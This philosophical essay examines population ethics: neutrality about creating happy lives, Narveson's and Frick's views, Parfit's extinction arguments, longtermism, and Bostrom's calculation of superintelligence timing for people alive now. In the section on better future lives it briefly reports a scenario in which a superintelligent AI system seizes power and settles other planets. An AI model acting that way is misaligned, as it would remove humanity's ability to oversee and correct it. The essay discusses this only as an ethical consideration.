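Frick thinks we have a reason now to avoid the combination of creating a child and its life not being worth living. When nothing could make the child's life worth living, the only way to avoid the combination is not to have the child. If we acquired a reason to give a child a life worth living only once we had created it, that reason would come too late to count against having the Wretched Child. Frick's view is close to Narveson's point in 1967 that there are two ways to comply with a conditional duty.

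The comparison with promises makes the asymmetry look less strange, but it cannot establish that the asymmetry is true. McMahan had already noticed the problem in the work of Gregory Kavka, who compared creating people to making promises but also held that creating happy people is valuable. McMahan replied that if creating happy people is valuable, we have a reason to do it that is weightier than any corresponding reason to make promises, so the analogy fails. A totalist will make the same objection to Frick. Making a promise and keeping it may leave the world no better than if nobody had promised anything, but a happy life contains pleasures and friendships that would otherwise not have existed.

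The defense must therefore rely mainly on the argument about properties. Frick sums up this argument by adapting a remark of the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, that we should deplore a person's lacking happiness, but not happiness's lacking a person. McMahan's 1981 criticism of Bennett is also a serious challenge to Frick. If it is a mistake to take account of the happiness of someone who never exists, it seems equally mistaken to take account of that person's misery. Yet we appear to take account of such misery whenever we approve of a decision not to have a miserable child.

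Frick can reply that his reason against having the Wretched Child comes from the outcome in which the child exists and suffers. A totalist can then ask why the outcome in which the Happy Child exists and flourishes doesn't provide a reason too. Frick concedes that his notion of a standard is asymmetrical, and that relying on it alone would beg the question. His argument about properties shows that when a couple remain childless, there is no child to feel sorry for. To conclude from this that they had no reason to have a child, we must also assume that failing to act on a reason always leaves someone to feel sorry for, and a totalist need not accept that. Frick does not claim to have a conclusive argument against totalists.

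Frick deals with the non-identity problem by adding that if we are going to create someone, we have reason to create the person whose life will be better. This is a reason to have one child rather than the other, not a reason to have either. Frick's justification is that, whoever we create, we have reason to want that person's life to go as well as possible. But if a child has a moderately good life, wanting it to go better for her own sake is not a reason to want a different child in her place. Frick acknowledges that, on his principle, a choice can be wrong even if it is worse for nobody. He keeps the asymmetry but gives up Narveson's version of the restriction.

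### What "neutral" can mean

Whether a couple have a duty to have a happy child is a separate question from whether the world would be better with the child in it. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) interpreted neutrality as the claim that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, at least when the person's well-being falls within some fairly wide range.

Even if adding someone is neither better nor worse than not adding them, the two cannot be exactly equally good. Suppose one person exists at level 10, and we could add a second person at level 5 or at level 8 without affecting the first. Write these outcomes as (10, 5) and (10, 8), and write (10, –) for adding nobody. If (10, 5) and (10, 8) are each exactly as good as (10, –), then they are exactly as good as each other. Yet (10, 8) is better, since it is better for the second person and no worse for the first.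 In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about the value of populations, Greaves calls the "equally good" reading "all but self-contradictory".

At most one level of well-being can therefore be exactly neutral. If that level is zero, adding any life worth living makes the world better, as the total view implies. If it is higher, say 5, each new person adds their well-being minus 5 to the value of the world. But then adding 100 people at level 4, whose lives are worth living, lowers the value by 100, while adding one person at –10, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers it by only 15, so adding the person who suffers would be better. Greaves calls this kind of result the Sadistic Conclusion.

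A defender of neutrality can try to keep a range of neutral levels by denying that two options must be equally good whenever neither is better. Broome mentions Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. The two options may be so different that neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal in value. If (10, –) is related in this way to both (10, 5) and (10, 8), we can consistently say that (10, 8) is better than (10, 5).

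Broome's main objection is to this more careful version. Three outcomes illustrate it: (10, –), (10, 5) and (9, 8). Adding someone at 5 is neutral, so (10, 5) is not worse than (10, –). And (9, 8) is better than (10, 5), because the second person gains 3 while the first loses only 1, and the result is more equal. So (9, 8) is not worse than (10, –) either. But the move from (10, –) to (9, 8) combines a loss to the existing person with a supposedly neutral addition. Something bad and something neutral should together be bad, yet here the addition has cancelled out the loss. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", and notes that it can cancel out good things as well as bad ones.

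This matters in practice because large policies and events affect population for centuries. Broome expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people. It will also change how many people ever live, for instance because the people it kills will have no more descendants and rising seas will force mass migration. If those population changes are neutral in the greedy sense, they may cancel the badness of the killing, and global warming would probably be neither good nor bad. Broome thought this was absurd and concluded that we have to reject neutrality about goodness. He admitted that rejecting it was hardly more comfortable, since we would then have to evaluate population changes that might matter more than anything else, without a good theory for doing so.

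Narveson would presumably say that (9, 8) *is* worse than (10, –), since one of his 1978 principles forbids adding people at the expense of those who otherwise exist. But (10, 5) is worse than (9, 8), so it would also have to be worse than (10, –), even though the newcomer has harmed nobody. One way to avoid this is to let the ranking of two outcomes depend on what else is available. Greaves describes theories that measure how far each person in an outcome falls short of the best life they could have had. If all three outcomes are available, (10, –) involves no shortfall, (9, 8) a shortfall of 1, and (10, 5) a shortfall of 3. If (9, 8) is not available, (10, 5) involves no shortfall and ranks level with (10, –).

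This gives Narveson the answers he would want in this example, but the simple version of the theory fails when different choices would produce entirely different people. If all their lives are worth living, nobody would have been better off in another outcome, so on this theory a mediocre future is no worse than an excellent one. Alternatively, we could say that outcomes are comparable only when they contain the same people. But then, as Greaves points out, even if adding one person turned everybody else's life from bliss into hell, we could not say that this was worse.

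### Mere addition

Parfit had raised a related problem in a note to his 1976 paper. Narveson had proposed a compromise between the average and total views, on which the mere addition of happy people, who affect nobody else, cannot make the world worse. Suppose that ten billion people live at level 100, and compare three outcomes:

| Outcome | People | Average | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
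| A | 10 billion at 100 | 100 | 1 trillion |
| A Plus | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 40 | 70 | 1.4 trillion |
| B | 20 billion at 76 | 76 | 1.52 trillion |

A Plus only adds happy people to A. B has as many people as A Plus, with higher average and total happiness and no inequality, so B must be better than A Plus on Narveson's compromise. Parfit concluded that if A Plus is as good as A, then B is better than A, and "we are back with the Total View".

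Narveson might object that he never said A Plus was *as good as* A, only that it was not worse. The argument then shows only that B is not worse than A, but this is still a large concession. Suppose we add 1.99 trillion people at 0.4 to A, instead of ten billion at 40, which brings the total to about 1.8 trillion. A population of two trillion people all at level 1 would be better than that, since it has a higher total (2 trillion), a higher average and no inequality. So it would not be worse than A, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Most people would find this nearly as hard to believe as the Repugnant Conclusion, on which the huge population would be *better* than A.

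One could deny that mere addition is harmless, on the ground that A Plus is unequal and A is not. Parfit replied that the people supposedly harmed by this inequality would, if anything, be glad of it, since without it they would not exist. One could also reason backwards from the judgment that B is worse than A. Since A Plus is worse than B, it must also be worse than A. Parfit admitted that this might look "grossly sophistical", but he thought a person-affecting principle sometimes needs such reasoning. For example, a woman planning a pregnancy might refuse a treatment that would prevent her future child's disability. Refusing is worse than accepting the treatment, and so wrong, while remaining childless is not wrong. We can conclude that refusing is also worse than remaining childless, even though the disabled child would have a life worth living. Similar reasoning might preserve the judgment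 that A is better than B, but Narveson would then have to give up his claim that adding happy people who affect nobody else cannot make the world worse.

### What Narveson conceded in 2017

Broome left open the possibility that neutrality is true as a claim about responsibility. Even if having a child would improve the world, a couple might do nothing wrong by not having one. In his 2017 paper, Narveson came close to this position. He asks whether a child's future happiness is, as far as it goes, a good reason to have the child, and answers "of course!" He suggests that readers may have misunderstood his earlier papers on this point. But in 1967 he had said that, apart from effects on others, "there is no moral reason" to bring a happy child into existence.

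Narveson still denies that being created benefits the child. He gives two answers to why the goodness of these lives should matter to us. Parents and benevolent people simply like there to be happy people, and good people are usually useful to those around them. The first answer sounds like what he had said about Smart's preference for the larger universe, and the second concerns effects on others. So although he now calls happy lives good in themselves, he doesn't explain how their goodness could give a *moral* reason to someone who is indifferent to it.

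Narveson is clearer about duties, where he distinguishes moral rules that society may enforce with punishment from those it may only encourage with praise. He holds that nobody may compel a couple to have children merely because the children would be happy, or prevent them from having any merely because the children would not be. Enforcement requires harm to actual people, by which he means people alive now, or at least within the lifetime of those making the choice. He also rejects the claim that prospective parents must first use their resources to help people who are suffering. In his view, failing to help those people is not harming them, and parents may give more weight to their own wish for a family.

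Narveson's later view on having miserable children is harder to reconcile with his earlier work. In 1967 he argued that parents have a duty not to have a child they know will be miserable. In 2017 he answered that people may have a child even if they expect bad results. McMahan had derived this result from Narveson's theory in 1981 and treated it as an objection. Narveson makes an exception for a baby with a horrible and soon fatal disease, but he doesn't explain why, and his argument about harm applies to that baby as much as to any other.

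Narveson's 1967 argument could have provided an explanation, since it didn't require comparing the child's life with non-existence. In 2017 he still holds that parents have "massive obligations" to a child once it is born. He could have said that people should not take on obligations they know they cannot meet, just as they should not make promises they know they cannot keep.

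## Human extinction and the origins of longtermism

Narveson's comparison between having children and making promises also bears on the question that closes his 1967 paper, whether there is "any moral point in the existence of a human race, as such". He thinks that, at least on utilitarian grounds, a universe with people would not be morally better than one without them. We might prefer the universe with people, especially since we couldn't live in the other one, but he considers this a matter of taste, as he did Smart's preference for the larger population. Without people, no question of duty arises, and he had already denied that we have a duty to create new duties.

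Narveson could still object to the end of the human race. A war or a plague would kill people who already exist, and on his principles, each of those deaths matters. Even a gradual end might be wrong on his view, because he allowed that there might be a duty to have children if the populace would otherwise suffer. That duty would plausibly apply if a last generation would otherwise grow old with nobody younger to feed or nurse them. But he denies that the absence of later generations is a moral loss in itself.

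### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

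Parfit's reason is the amount of history that may lie ahead. The Earth will remain inhabitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second. The rest might still happen after a war that killed 99% of people, provided that the survivors could rebuild, but not after a war that killed everyone.

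Parfit pointed out that two very different groups could agree with him. Classical utilitarians such as Sidgwick would say that destroying mankind would be by far the greatest conceivable crime, because it would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. Other people see little value in the mere sum of happiness and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would object to destroying mankind because the highest achievements of these kinds still lie in the future. Parfit expected the most progress in his own subject, non-religious ethics, because few people had ever made it their life's work and many people began to study it systematically only around 1960.

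Parfit rejected the total view in the same book, so the appeal to achievements matters here. It allows someone to think extinction would be a disaster without thinking that more happy people are always better. It is even compatible with the person-affecting restriction, which covers only the part of morality about well-being. Narveson would probably not be persuaded, since he left questions about what is valuable in itself to aesthetics. The appeal also gives less support to very large populations than the total view does, because a civilisation of ten billion people might achieve as much in science and justice as one of ten trillion.

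### A thousand years without children

Parfit's wars involve killing, which Narveson also condemns. In his 2017 draft, Parfit described a case without killing. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that makes them unable to have children. Everyone chooses these long lives, and human history ends when the last person dies.

Some pessimists would say that human extinction would not be bad, because life involves so much suffering. Parfit thought their view had been fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but expected our successors to be able to prevent most suffering. Some optimists would also see nothing bad in extinction. They think most lives are worth living, but hold that an outcome cannot be worse, or an act wrong, if it would be worse for no one. Parfit called these principles "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so, since we may doubt that anything could be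 bad if it would be bad for nobody.

Parfit's argument against the principles relies on choices like that of the woman who could wait two months to conceive. He thinks such choices prove that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. But it doesn't follow that extinction would be bad. Parfit distinguished the question of whether more people should exist from that of which people should exist if their number is fixed, and he granted that the first is harder. Narveson could give up the restriction when parents are choosing between possible children, as he did in 1978, and stay neutral about whether there are any children at all.

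Parfit's positive reason for avoiding extinction was what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy. His late view that being created can benefit people adds another reason, because extinction would prevent those benefits. But that view doesn't settle this case by itself, because his Wide Dual Principle also counts it in an outcome's favour if each person in it receives a greater benefit, and here everyone gets a thousand years.

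### From Parfit to longtermism

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the stronger claim that our actions today matter most for their effects on the far future, which they take to begin roughly a century from now. They name two predecessors. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that total utilitarianism implies we should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles space. In 2013, Nick Beckstead argued from somewhat broader assumptions that doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory matters most.

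In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer (2024) lists Parfit with Bostrom and Beckstead among those who think the happiness of trillions of possible people gives us overwhelming moral reason to avoid extinction. The list is fair to Parfit's conclusion, but it leaves out the reasons he offered in 1984 to people who don't care about the sum of happiness.

A simple sum shows how future lives come to dominate on the total view. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth and lasts 10,000 more centuries, with ten billion lives in each. That makes 100 trillion future lives. Suppose that eight billion people are alive now, that the survivors of Parfit's smaller war would rebuild without reducing the number of future lives, and that each death counts as the loss of one life:

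| Change | Deaths | Future lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| From peace to a war that kills 99% | 7.92 billion | None |
| From that war to one that kills everyone | 80 million | 100 trillion |

If all these lives are equally good, the second loss is more than 12,000 times as great as the first on the total view. On the neutral view, the 100 trillion lives don't count, so the second loss is 1/99 of the first. Parfit believed that most people rank the two losses this way.

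On the neutral view, extinction can also be bad because it would cut short people's projects. People write books for later readers, start research that others will have to finish, and save money for their grandchildren. If it is bad for people when such projects fail, even after their deaths, extinction would be bad for nearly everyone alive today, including those whom the smaller war would have killed anyway. But the size of this loss depends on how many people have such projects and how much they care about them, not on how many centuries humanity might have lasted.

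Greaves and MacAskill compare the cost of reducing extinction risk with that of protecting people from malaria. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Averaging published estimates, they put the risk that a pandemic will cause extinction in the next century at about 1 in 22,000, and they assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce this risk by a hundredth. If there are 100 trillion lives to come, each $100 of this spending saves about 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than bednets do. If there are 10,000 times as many lives to come, each $100 saves about 200. A one-in-a-billion chance that humanity fills the solar system would be enough to justify the larger estimate of lives to come.

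So even on the total view, the case for preventing pandemics depends on how seriously one takes remote possibilities. On the neutral view, the case nearly disappears, because by the same figures preventing extinction would save only about 0.0000015 of a present life per $100. This figure omits the smaller pandemics that the spending would also prevent, but those are reasons to care about the next hundred years.

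### Better lives for whoever will exist

Greaves and MacAskill accept that person-affecting views tend to imply that premature extinction is not very bad in itself. They reply that we can also influence how well future people live, since there will be many of them either way. Their main example is artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in virtually every domain. An authoritarian leader who controlled such a system could crush all opposition and eventually hand power to an artificial successor that never dies. Or the system itself might seize power and settle other planets. The population in such futures could be enormous, though it might consist mostly of conscious AIs. If the regime lasted as long as civilisation, slightly improving the odds of a better outcome today could affect all of those lives.

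This makes longtermism less dependent on the total view, but the remaining example is the one for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence. They rely on surveys of experts and their own judgment to estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points. The example also works only if the later population is conscious. If unconscious machines replaced us, that would again be extinction, and the neutral view would count only the harm to those who existed beforehand.

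The non-identity problem is a more basic obstacle. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill borrows Parfit's example of a hiker who drops a piece of glass that may one day cut a child. MacAskill concludes that harm matters whenever it occurs. Narveson can agree if the child would have existed anyway, as in the case of the builder's loose railing. But a policy that shapes the next thousand years will also change who is born. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, therefore disputes MacAskill's premise that we can make future people's lives go better. If our choice means that Bob will exist instead of Angela, we have not improved either of their lives, even if Bob is happier than Angela would have been. Plant concludes that we cannot help people in the far future, and that the neutral view, if correct, would be a severe challenge to longtermism.

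Greaves and MacAskill answer that a theory is implausible if it cannot compare two futures merely because they contain different people. They prefer theories that match each person in the smaller population with a counterpart in the larger one and compare their well-being. On these theories, if ten billion people live at level 40 in one future and ten billion others live at level 80 in another, the second future is better, although nobody in it would have been worse off in the first.

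One can therefore accept Narveson's neutral view without his person-affecting restriction, being neutral about adding happy people but still wanting whoever exists to be as happy as possible. Frick's theory combines these attitudes, and Narveson's 1978 rule that parents should have the happier child suggests the same combination. Someone who accepts either the theory or the rule could be a longtermist about the quality of future lives. But anyone who insists that every improvement must be better for somebody in particular, as Narveson again seemed to do in 2017, will think there is little we can improve in the far future.

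### Pummer on future suffering

The total view compares one person's happiness with another's. Theron Pummer tries to explain why we should improve the future without making such comparisons. Pummer asks what someone could say for or against an act from their own point of view. Nobody can complain about never having been created, so future happiness does not *require* us to create anyone. But a person who suffers can complain about it, even if her life is well worth living overall.

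Taken alone, these claims would make it wrong to have almost any child and would seem to make extinction a duty. Pummer avoids this by distinguishing reasons that require an act from reasons that merely permit it. You may refuse to save a stranger if you would lose your legs, because that loss permits you not to do what you would otherwise have to do. Similarly, the happiness in a child's life can make it permissible to create the child despite the suffering.

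Suppose we can create Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, or Bobby, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, or nobody. Amy's suffering counts against creating her. If she were the only possible child, her happiness would still make it permissible to create her. But it can't justify creating her rather than Bobby, who would be just as happy, so choosing Amy is wrong. Pummer applies the same reasoning to climate change. If we keep burning fossil fuels, the people who live in two centuries will probably suffer more than the different people who would have lived if we had cut emissions. Their suffering gives us a reason to cut emissions, even if their lives are worth living.

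Pummer's explanation works less well when the futures differ only in happiness. If Amy would have 40 years of happiness, Bobby would have 60, and neither would suffer at all, Pummer accepts that we may create either. He thinks this is hard to believe only because it is hard to imagine a life with no suffering, not even mild boredom. If each would also suffer for six months, he uses a further principle to conclude that we may not create Amy instead of Bobby. Bobby's extra happiness partly "silences" the reason against creating him, so the reason against creating Amy is stronger.

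This makes the importance of extra happiness depend oddly on suffering. If we add one day of suffering to each life in the first case, creating Amy becomes wrong, although the difference in happiness is the same. The reason to prefer Bobby also can never be stronger than the reason provided by Amy's suffering, which here lasts a single day. Pummer's view therefore supports strong efforts to prevent a miserable future, but only weak efforts to replace a pleasant future with a magnificent one.

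Pummer concludes that there is powerful moral pressure to address climate change and avoid various forms of civilisational collapse. He finds no such pressure to settle space merely to increase total happiness, or to avoid extinction for the sake of future happiness, though he doesn't deny that there are other reasons to avoid extinction. His claims are about what we ought to do, and he takes no position on whether a world with more happy people would be better.

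However, his view does not fully protect present people from the claims of future ones. He finds it plausible that we could permissibly do something very likely to create 10<sup>20</sup> happy people, even if this meant failing to save 100 people who exist anyway. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality About Creating Good Lives*, raises a similar problem for theories about which outcomes are better. If neutrality is true, future lives cannot *outweigh* severe harm to present people, however many there are. But if neutrality is "greedy" in Broome's sense, enough future lives can still *offset* the harm, so the result is no longer worse. Steele concludes that critics of longtermism would do better to challenge its empirical assumptions. Offsetting gives longtermists only limited help, though, since we have no reason to bring about an outcome that is merely not worse.

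### Bostrom on people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if we consider only existing people. He compares launching superintelligence with risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine might keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching now rather than never raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

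The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the same calculation would allow a risk of at most one third. Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer. People keep dying in the meantime, so in most of his models the best delay is no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

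The total view implies very different advice. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, a year's delay would be worth that many deaths if it reduced the risk of extinction by even a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds Bostrom's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of him, because his earlier writing about the far future helped to found longtermism. But in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that other important factors would affect which timing is best all things considered, and he leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

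*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also leaves out some of what existing people have at stake. A reader's comment on the paper objects that besides long and healthy lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Narveson's view can count these wishes, because they belong to people who exist. Someone who would give up centuries of extra life to protect humanity's survival should not accept a 97% risk of human extinction, even if they are neutral about creating happy people.
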